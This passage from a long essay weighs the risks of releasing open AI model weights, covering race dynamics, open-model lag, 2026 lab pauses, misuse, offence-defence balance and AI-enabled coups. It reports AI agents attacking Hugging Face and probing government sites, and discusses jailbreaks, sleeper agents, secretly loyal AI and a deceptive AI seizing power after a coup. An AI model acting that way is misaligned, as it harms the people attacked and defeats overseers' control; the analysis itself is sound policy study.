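Open release could add teams and reduce the differences in capability between them, which resembles lowering µ. It could also let teams learn more about one another, because anyone can test a published model. All of these changes tend to raise the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing technologies and discoveries to reduce enmity, which lowers the risk. In their model, if nobody knows any team's capability, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as safe as two with an enmity of 1. Supporters of openness could therefore accept the model and still argue that sharing reduces enmity enough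 to offset the extra competitors.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that only the first AI matters, so it leaves out any rival system that might stop a dangerous winner. It shows why a leader would take risks, but it cannot be used to compare those risks with the possible benefits of a balance of power.

### What a competitor gets from open weights

Alexander and Bostrom were writing about code and ideas, and imagined that a competitor with the right algorithm could build a superintelligence. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would require a lot of computing resources. He was more afraid of large secret projects, and wanted public opinion to turn against them. OpenAI says it realised early in 2017 that it would need vast amounts of computing power, costing billions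 of dollars a year.

By August 2026, Alexander had changed his mind about part of his argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he wrote that he had opposed OpenAI's original plan because he assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with an open model could then be "their own frontier lab". He now thinks people with open weights can use a model but cannot improve on it. He describes himself as neutral about open weights, although he expects criminals to misuse them.

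His claim is roughly right about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards or improve it at one task, but it doesn't make the model much more capable in general. It can therefore make a user more dangerous, but it seldom adds a competitor to the race to superintelligence.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, weakens the claim more. The answers contain some of what the first model's developer spent a great deal of money to achieve, so a follower can catch up for less. Overtaking is harder, because a model cannot learn a skill directly from the answers of a model that lacks it. Distillation also works on hosted models, since customers can collect the answers. The operator can try to detect and block this, but not when people run the model themselves from published weights.

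CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards, worked with its British counterpart to test Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it significantly worse than the newest frontier models at computer attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that it still outperformed the previous best open model, and suggests that distillation may explain the remaining gap. If so, copying a model's answers may pass on its common skills more easily than its rarest ones, but this is conjecture.

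Followers seem to need less computing power than leaders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. It estimates 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, though it calls this figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index, which combines many tests, so Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth of the computation. Distillation and better training methods could each account for some of the difference.

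A tenth is still an enormous amount of computation. A chip that performed 400 trillion operations a second would need about 460 years to train Kimi K2.5. Alexander's claim therefore holds for everyone who downloads a model except a few companies and governments with large data centres. Sutskever had such competitors in mind when he wrote of someone with an overwhelming amount of hardware. Bostrom's argument requires only one of them to be careless.

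The cost of training makes the argument weaker than it was in 2015. It narrows the possible Dr. Amorals from everyone with an internet connection to a few wealthy organisations, which governments can find more easily. Open weights also give those organisations less than the full openness Bostrom discussed, because the training data and code usually stay secret. The organisations can study the model, build on it and use it to write code for their research, but they still have to work out how to make a better one.

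### How far behind open models are

The open-weight lag is how long the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since the beginning of the year at four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

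The lag depends on how strict the comparison is. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if, allowing for uncertainty in the scores, it had at least a 5% chance of being better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months.

Open models may trail closed ones by more than six months. Epoch observes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve results on public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, so the gap may be larger than outsiders can measure.

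In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at computer attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the longer attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

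AISI warns that its results apply only to cyber tasks and do not predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has grown again. Together, the measurements suggest that the best closed models are four to eight months ahead of open models, and that this lead has not changed dramatically.

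### The pauses of 2026

Several laboratories stopped some of their work in 2026, so this lead can be compared with real pauses. OpenAI paused part of the reward-based training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned reward-based training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

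All of these pauses were much shorter than four months. If open models had been the only competition, OpenAI could have stopped everything for two weeks and kept at least three and a half months of its lead. A six-month pause, like the one in Bostrom's example, would use up the whole lead on most of the estimates and leave less than two months on the largest.

That arithmetic assumes that open developers would keep improving at the same speed while the leader paused. But some of them learn from the leader's models and published ideas, so a pause at the frontier might also slow them down as they caught up. The pauses so far have been too short and too partial to test this.

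In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). A pause that ends when a condition is met, instead of on a set date, is closer to what Dr. Good would do, but it has a greater downside if work on the safeguards takes longer than OpenAI's lead lasts.

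OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A company that withholds a finished model loses sales but does not necessarily lose its lead, because its researchers may still be able to use the model. Bostrom's argument is about the harder decision to stop making a system more capable.

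### A race among closed laboratories

A leading laboratory's nearest rivals are usually other closed laboratories. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later. Epoch AI scores the three models between 155.3 and 156.6, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in each score. Kimi K2.5, an open model released a few days before the first two, scored 148.2. If one of the three laboratories had paused for a month that spring, it might have fallen behind the other two while staying well ahead of every open competitor.

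Anthropic changed its safety policy that same month. It had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Bostrom had predicted that a developer would do this in a close race, but competition from closed developers was enough to cause it.

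Supporters of open release can fairly say that keeping weights secret has not given the laboratories much room to wait. If all open releases had stopped in January 2026, Anthropic would still have faced competition from OpenAI and Google. But Anthropic's change of policy doesn't show that openness is harmless, because the company made its willingness to pause depend on the size of its lead, and anything that shortens the lead makes a pause less likely. The pauses in August show that a company without a firm pledge will sometimes stop part of its work, at least after an accident.

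*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from OpenAI's early years, argues that OpenAI made the race more dangerous by becoming a credible rival to DeepMind, whether or not it published anything. The essay treats sharing results as a separate danger, because it made it easier for others to become rivals, some of whom might care less about safety.

The racing model allows a rough comparison of these effects. Suppose that µ = 1, enmity is full and no team knows any team's capability. A lone team has no reason to take risks. A second team raises the risk from 0 to 50%, while a sixth raises it only from 80% to 83%. In this model, the first few competitors add most of the risk, and an extra one that enters with the help of open weights adds little. But open release may also bring the existing teams closer together in capability. If it halved µ in a race of five teams, the risk would rise from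 80% to 90%.

Open release could have a much larger effect if the closed laboratories stopped racing one another. Suppose the three leading companies agreed to wait together while they solved a safety problem. They would no longer worry about losing a few weeks to each other, and how long they could wait would depend on their joint lead over developers of open models, who would then be their nearest competitors. A lead of four to eight months might or might not be enough to solve the problem.

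The three companies could ask the strongest open developers, such as Moonshot, to join the agreement. Those developers would have to stop training new models, whether or not they planned to publish them. Anyone outside the agreement with enough chips to continue AI development could still use the models already published, so earlier releases could shorten a pause even if all their developers had agreed to it.

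## Misuse, defence and weights that cannot be recalled

Most people who download a model will never compete with a frontier laboratory, but they can use the model for as long as they like and for any purpose. The danger depends on how much harm they can do with it and whether others can use the same model to prevent that harm.

### What a developer gives up

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 after Amazon told the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Anthropic found the order so hard to follow that it withdrew both models entirely. The order could stop people using the models because they ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

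A developer that publishes a model's weights will not notice a user who spends weeks planning an attack, and could not cut that user off if it did. If somebody discovers a flaw later, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. Users can also train away the safeguards.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same problems, but also says that open weights have significant benefits for research and commerce, particularly for people with few resources. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) says that open weights also allow more open research and testing. It describes 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer, and finds little research so far on safety tools designed for them.

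Hosted models can also be dangerous, as the jailbreak showed, but their developers can limit how long the danger lasts. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone uses a model to cause a disaster, and the developer discovers this danger after three months. If the developer then withdraws the model, the total risk is about 3%. If the weights are public and nothing else changes, the risk over ten years is about 70%. In practice, defences might improve, or newer models might make the old one useless to an attacker. Releasing weights publicly is therefore most dangerous when defences take a long time to build.

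### A paperclip goal chosen on purpose

In Bostrom's story, nobody wants the machine to turn the Earth into paperclips. Public weights would let somebody choose such a goal deliberately. A user of a hosted model can type in an open-ended goal, but the developer's training still affects how the model responds. Somebody with the weights can try to train the goal into the model, so that it persists in every copy and conversation. If this worked, training would have given the model an open-ended final goal, which is the hardest premise of the paperclip argument to establish for ordinary language models.

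A developer could align its model perfectly and still not prevent misuse if it releases the weights. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that open weights are "impossible to permanently align", because anyone can download them and retrain the model. The person who does so need not be malicious, and might give an agent an absurd goal as a joke without believing that it could do any damage.

The agent would still have to overpower everyone else, many of whom would have the same model. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a forum post, argues that rogue open models would not gain much power by spreading across the internet, and that the greater worry is AIs that seize power from inside influential institutions. This argument is reasonable if the rogue model starts with few resources and its opponents can defend themselves. If attacking takes far fewer resources than defending, even a weak rogue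 model or a person with an obedient AI could do enormous damage.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

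Bostrom's main example concerns the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and others would have made the same discovery anyway. Governments might have been willing to ban glass after a few cities had been destroyed, but pieces of it would have remained everywhere.

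Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

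The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend the year making a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. An AI that made difficult laboratory work easier could move the world towards the second case without inventing anything new.

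Bostrom had already applied this reasoning to openness in 2017. He imagined that engineering a destructive microorganism became cheap while protection against it stayed prohibitively expensive. In a multipolar world, somebody would probably release it eventually, whether by accident, in a war, for blackmail or out of a wish to destroy. One release would be enough to cause a catastrophe, so every additional actor with the technology adds to the danger. Even if biology did not favour attackers so strongly, superintelligent AIs might invent a weapon that did. He suggested that global coordination might be easier if fewer actors had advanced AI to begin with.

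Restricting access would not remove every black ball. Bostrom also describes a "safe first strike", in which whichever of two great powers attacks first can destroy the other's nuclear weapons and survive. Either government could then start a war for fear of being attacked first, even if no one else had the technology.

The economist Robin Hanson writes in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely extreme cases leads to bad policy. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, also doubts that new technology shifts the balance between attack and defence much, and points to the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict.

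*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between offence and defence. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it much easier to destroy a city but also made their owners afraid to fight one another. The historical record is still some reason to doubt predictions that each new technology will let individuals kill millions. But it cannot rule out a technology that would destroy civilisation, because nobody would be collecting data if an earlier generation had invented one.

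### What happens when both sides invest more

In Bostrom's examples, the technology itself makes attack easier than defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the balance can also depend on how much both sides invest. This is relevant because giving everyone a better AI is rather like giving attackers and defenders more staff at the same time.

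In one of their models, a piece of software has N undiscovered flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random. Defenders repair the flaws they find, so attackers can use only those that the defenders have missed. The expected number of these is

A × (N − D)/N.

Suppose that N = 100. If each side finds 10 flaws, the attackers can expect to use 9 of theirs. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. More investment by both sides helps the attackers at first, because the two sides find mostly different flaws, but eventually hurts them, because the defenders miss so few.

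Defenders do better if they work harder or start earlier. If they always find twice as many flaws as the attackers, the attackers have at most 12.5 usable flaws on average. If the defenders have found 80 before the attackers begin, attackers who find 50 can use only 10 of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that defenders benefit when both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might with automated tools. Open weights could strengthen this effect by giving both sides the same model. If that model always found the same flaws, defenders who searched as hard as attackers would find every flaw the attackers could use. The similarity that makes AI systems poor checks on one another could therefore make them better at defending software.

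In the model, nobody adds new flaws and defenders repair every flaw they find. In reality, programmers keep writing faulty code, and a hospital may go on using an old version of a program long after its maker has fixed the flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the short-term effect of automation is ambiguous, but they expect defenders to win in the long run if their tools can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

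Missile defence probably favours attackers at every level of investment. If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, an attack with ten missiles scores one hit on average. An attack with a thousand scores a hundred, even though the defenders have fired a hundred times as many interceptors. More investment would eventually favour the defenders only if they could cover every path to the target.

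Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. A program has a limited number of flaws, but an attacker might choose among a vast number of possible pathogens, and a vaccine usually protects against only one or a few of them. That makes it hard for vaccines alone to protect against every possible attack. Filtering indoor air is more promising because the same filter can remove many different pathogens.

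### Building defences without a central protector

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to develop such defences as quickly as possible. In *d/acc* (2025), he explains the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that people should speed up technologies that help with protection more than with attack, without giving central authorities more power.

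He imagines a new virus in 2042. Most buildings already have good ventilation and air filters, and people carry pocket testers that detect the virus after a software update. Anyone with ordinary medical equipment can soon make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months, although twenty years earlier the same virus might have been five times worse than Covid.

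An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose a virus would normally spread from each infected person to four others. If filters prevented half of those infections, and masks and isolation prevented 60% of the rest, each person would infect 0.8 others on average. None of these measures would have to work perfectly, and nobody would have to identify the attacker in advance.

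Buterin does not think wide access is enough by itself. He criticises people who want to decentralise AI but neglect defence, because a world that favours attackers will face constant danger until a catastrophe happens or somebody takes permanent control as its protector. He also distrusts plans that rely on a central authority, because the authority may be the source of the danger. He notes that research funded by several major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic.

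He found one objection to his first essay especially convincing. If superintelligence is only a few years away, people won't have time to build the defences, so they must also slow down dangerous work. His first answer is legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give those owners a strong reason to secure their computers and laboratories, whoever had released the AI.

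If that were not enough, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips might need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running, and the bodies would have no practical way to authorise some chips and not others. This would still work after a large model's weights had spread, because they are of little use without hardware to run them. But he would exempt consumer hardware, so people could still run a small model such as Muse Glimmer at home.

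In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), Buterin continues this work by discussing "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. The programme's main weakness is speed, because a company can publish a model in an afternoon, but improving the air in the world's buildings would take many years.

### Cyber defence in 2026

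Defenders can work faster in software, and events in 2026 give some evidence of how wide access affects them. That spring, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking abilities. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available. The company Aisle also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. This suggests that withholding Mythos gave defenders less time than Anthropic might have hoped, although reproducing a result can be easier than finding it first.

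Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, sees an advantage for companies that use the same open-source library, because they can share the cost of having AI search it for flaws. If a thorough search cost $20,000 and a thousand companies used the library, each would pay only $20. An attacker would have to pay for the whole search, but could use a single missed flaw against all of them.

*Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* warns that restricting models also limits what startups and independent researchers can do for defenders. Hugging Face's experience supports this, because when it was attacked it relied on open models after failing to get capable enough frontier ones. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, so keeping the weights secret had not prevented it. The incident shows that a defender may need a model it can run without anybody's permission,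 though one incident cannot show whether open models help defenders more often than attackers.

Defenders could also get a head start. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4, to be more permissive about security work. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests that if open models seem likely to catch up with closed ones, developers should have to let people use each model for defence before publishing its weights. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this would let defenders find many of the flaws before attackers began. A head start would help less with biology, where vaccines and new ventilation take time even after a warning.

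### Marginal risk and a trial in a laboratory

A model that gives accurate answers about dangerous biology may add little danger if people can easily find the same answers elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore argued that researchers should measure marginal risk, the extra risk a model creates beyond what people can already do without it. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk.

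An experiment needs a comparison group to measure marginal risk. *Public Weights?*, a blog post from the time of Meta's Llama 2 model, discusses an experiment that had no group working without a language model. The writer guessed that such a group would have done quite a bit worse, but a prediction market gave this only a 17% chance. The writer also expected that public models without safeguards would make attacks significantly easier within a few years, even if they did not yet.

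Hong and colleagues ran an experiment with such a comparison group in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

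The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and this difference was close to statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

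This is the best kind of evidence available, because it measures what people do in a laboratory rather than how well a model answers questions. It counts against claims that the AI of mid-2025 could turn most novices into capable virologists. It is much weaker evidence about people with some training, who may need help with only a few difficult steps, or about the stronger models that companies have released since. Given the measured lag, open models had probably reached the general level of the models in the trial by the spring of 2026.

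Marginal risk can also be misleading when developers publish one model after another. Suppose each of ten models makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Every developer could truthfully say its release added little, but together the ten releases would make success about six times as likely. A fair assessment has to compare a new model both with the previous one and with a world in which nobody had published any of them.

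### Which harms could kill everyone

Bostrom counts a civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. The vulnerable world hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology were able to kill everyone.

Cyberattacks would be unlikely to cause extinction by themselves, even if they shut down hospitals and power stations. A cyberattack that started a nuclear war would be far more dangerous, but the war would cause most of the deaths. As Alexander points out, anthrax, ricin and botulinum, the traditional weapons of bioterrorists, do not scale. To cause extinction, an attacker would have to deliver them to nearly everyone.

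A contagious virus would not need this, because its victims would spread it. Such a virus is the most plausible way for a small group of people to kill billions with AI's help, but killing everyone would be harder still. The virus would have to reach isolated communities and defeat quarantine, or an attacker would have to release several different ones. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* gives more weight to the danger that a state such as North Korea becomes capable of killing billions. A state has laboratories and trained staff, so AI might supply the one thing it lacks. But a state would also usually want its own leaders and population to survive, so it has a strong reason not to release something it could not control.

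The other plausible route to extinction is an AI far more capable than today's, which might pursue its own open-ended goal or invent weapons for someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The biology trial provides little reassurance about such an AI, because an assistant's struggle to help a novice grow cells is weak evidence about a system that could design new pathogens and run the laboratory itself.

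### Whether smaller disasters would bring a ban in time

Alexander does not want to put effort into banning open weights now. He argues that the public hates paying to prepare for disasters but is eager to react, or overreact, after one happens, as it did after 9/11 and Covid, so campaigners should demand early action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

He thinks this is true of a takeover by a superintelligence, but not of criminals using open models. A superintelligence would try to hide its plans until it could win with one sudden attack. If hackers used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. Terrorists have mostly been bad at using biological weapons. Among the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list, the median number of deaths is zero. AI would make such attacks twice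 as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so an early sign might be an anthrax letter campaign that killed two people instead of one. He expects governments would then panic and ban everything.

He admits that progress might be too fast for this. Bioterrorism is so rare that there might be no attempts between when AI doubles the effectiveness of an attack and when it multiplies it by a thousand, about nine doublings later. If terrorists made one attempt every two years on average and each doubling took a year, the chance of no attempt in that period would be about 1%. If each doubling took four months, the chance would be 22%, and if each took one month, 69%.

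Alexander thinks it more likely that AI would also encourage more people to try. In the fastest case, if attempts became four times as common, the chance of no warning would fall from 69% to 22%. He also expects hacking alone to get people's attention. That seems right, as hacking has already alarmed governments, but alarm about computer security might not lead to rules that stop somebody making a biological virus.

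The warning also has to be recognisable. If somebody plans an attack with a hosted model, the company may have a record of the conversations, but if they use a downloaded one, investigators may never learn that AI was involved unless they find the computer. Most failed attacks have been the work of ordinary, incompetent terrorists, and a failed attack planned with AI might look the same.

Even a quick and well-informed ban could not remove copies that people already had. It could stop developers from publishing stronger models and hosting companies from offering existing ones, and make it harder to get the hardware needed to run large models at scale. This fits Alexander's argument as long as a weak model causes the first disaster before anyone publishes a model capable of causing extinction. The ban would also require the cooperation of China, where developers make many of the best open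 models, or some way to keep new Chinese releases from spreading.

The argument fails if a model already in circulation is dangerous enough. One release might be much stronger than the last, or people might discover after a model is published that better training or software makes it far more capable. Governments would then have to protect people from a model that anyone with a copy could keep on a hard drive. They could still control some of the physical steps an attacker needs. For example, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This safeguard does not depend on which model an attacker has, but it has to be in place before somebody uses a model to make a pathogen that could kill everyone.

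## Concentrated control and the arrangements between monopoly and open release

One way to control a dangerous technology such as DNA synthesis is to allow only a few closely monitored companies to use it. Some people want to treat the most capable AI the same way. This would make misuse by outsiders harder, but everyone else would depend on the people in control. If those people had the only powerful AI and turned it against everyone else, it could cause a catastrophe even while doing exactly what they wanted.

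### Coups without soldiers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, go on strike or warn others. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check. If AI systems did all these jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer have to win anyone's support.

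Suppose that a coup needs 1,000 people, and that each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real soldiers do not decide independently. They stay loyal to a democracy partly because they expect others to, and many coups succeed by making success look inevitable. Even so, if AI replaces most of the participants, fewer people have the chance to stop the coup.

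Developers could train AI soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Copies of one model are likely to make the same choice, so they might all refuse to join a coup or all obey its leader. An army of them could therefore be a better check on a coup than human soldiers, or no check at all, depending largely on who decides what the model learns.

Leaders could ask for loyalty openly. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to want military robots to follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The army rushes to deploy them because a rival country is doing the same.

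An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace engineers with AI systems that obey only him, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, and eventually an army would buy weapons designed or run by one of these systems. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. When the report appeared in April 2025, such deception was basic and easy to discover. It would also have been very difficult to train it into a prominent model without colleagues noticing, but automating AI research would remove those colleagues.

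A small group with far better AI than everyone else could stage a coup even if the army's systems had not been built to be loyal to it. It could hack into military robots or, if the army had none, use its own robots to design and build weapons in secret. It would not have to match the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the fighting.

The argument requires AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and most of the scenarios also require governments to rely on it. The motive is easier to establish, since there were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, although they have since become less common. Mature democracies have rarely had coups, but the report attributes this largely to the loyalty of soldiers, whose cooperation would no longer be needed if their work were automated.

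### From tyranny to extinction

A coup would normally leave most people alive, because its leaders want to rule them. But a ruler who took power with AI might be much harder to remove than any dictator so far. Dictatorships end when the dictator's supporters desert him, when people rebel, or when he dies without a strong successor. AI systems could replace the supporters, suppress rebellions and keep pursuing the ruler's goals indefinitely after he dies. If the coup took place in the leading AI country, the ruler might also dominate other countries, and then no foreign power could intervene.

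A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting that long. A tyranny that never ended would be an existential catastrophe even if the population kept growing.

A coup would most plausibly cause extinction if the ruler's AI were misaligned. A ruler who has dismissed his soldiers and officials has few people left to check whether the AI is as loyal as it seems. Forethought expects that a coup with a deceptive AI might well succeed until the AI took power for itself. In Bostrom's story, the paperclip maximiser has to overcome humanity's resistance, but after a coup the ruler would already have broken much of that resistance and given the AI an army.

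A coup could also start a war, if other nuclear powers attacked the country before it could dominate them. And a ruler whose machines did all the work would not need a population to tax or employ, so people's survival would depend on what the ruler wanted. Few rulers have wanted everyone dead. Somebody who cares only about extinction therefore has less reason to fear concentrated power than somebody who cares about every permanent loss. They still have some reason to fear it, because a coup makes a misaligned AI more dangerous.

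### One decision-making agency for the world

Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the task of making AI do what its designers intend. The "political problem" is how to get people who gain power through AI to use it for the common good. A coup carried out with a loyal AI is a failure to solve the political problem.

Bostrom thinks that avoiding such a failure is different from preventing anyone from having authority over the whole world. He distinguishes between a singleton and a small group capturing the future to suit its own interests. A singleton is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top, which can solve major global bargaining problems. It could be run by a dictator or by a democratic world federation, so somebody could oppose capture by a small group and still want a singleton. A small group could also capture the future without a singleton if, for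 example, ten rival dictators divided it among themselves.

Bostrom thinks openness makes both a monopoly and a singleton less likely. He calls the lower chance of a monopoly "attractive", but says the lower chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic". Independent powers may be unable to stop one another from racing, or to keep a cheap and devastating weapon from everyone who might use it. A singleton could pause AI development worldwide while researchers fixed a safety problem. Largely for this reason, he tentatively judges that the political effects of a closer race would increase existential risk on balance.

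But a singleton could make a single mistake permanent. When several countries govern themselves, people can compare the results, copy the policies that work and sometimes flee badly run countries. If a world agency adopted a bad policy or relied on a misaligned AI, nobody outside it could correct the mistake. Forethought similarly objects to concentrating AI development in one national project, because the government and army would then depend on a single supplier.

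The choice depends partly on how long a divided world would stay dangerous. Suppose that founding a singleton carries a 20% chance of a permanent disaster and no risk afterwards, while a world without one has a 0.5% risk every year. The divided world's total risk would stay below 20% for the first 44 years and then exceed it. If better defences gradually reduced the yearly risk, the total might never reach 20%. No one knows the real numbers, and a singleton that remained vulnerable to coups would have a yearly risk of its own.

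States might also coordinate on AI while remaining independent in other matters. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes that countries jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. The project would have a monopoly, in law or in practice, and would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Its design draws heavily on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries once jointly owned communications satellites, and avoids locking in major decisions where possible.

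That last feature partly answers the worry about final mistakes. The coup report advises against centralising AI unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, but its warning applies less to a project that several governments can inspect and stop. International ownership would not fix a flaw in the AI itself, however, so a misaligned superintelligence would leave twenty joint owners as badly off as a single country that owned it alone.

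### What lies between monopoly and open release

Developers can combine several ways of sharing AI without publishing every model. Broad hosted access lets people use a model while its operator watches for misuse, but it offers much less protection against the operator. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently make some of Claude's answers worse when customers appeared to be using them to train competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objected that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. An operator planning to seize power could likewise give its opponents worse answers, or keep its best model for itself.

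A developer could instead publish a model's weights after a delay. According to Astral Codex Ten, the existing gap of about six months between closed and open models is useful because the best closed models, if aligned, could use that time to warn people about the dangers of open ones and help prepare for them. A delay does not protect against a coup by the people who have the model first, and during a fast takeoff six months might be enough time for one.

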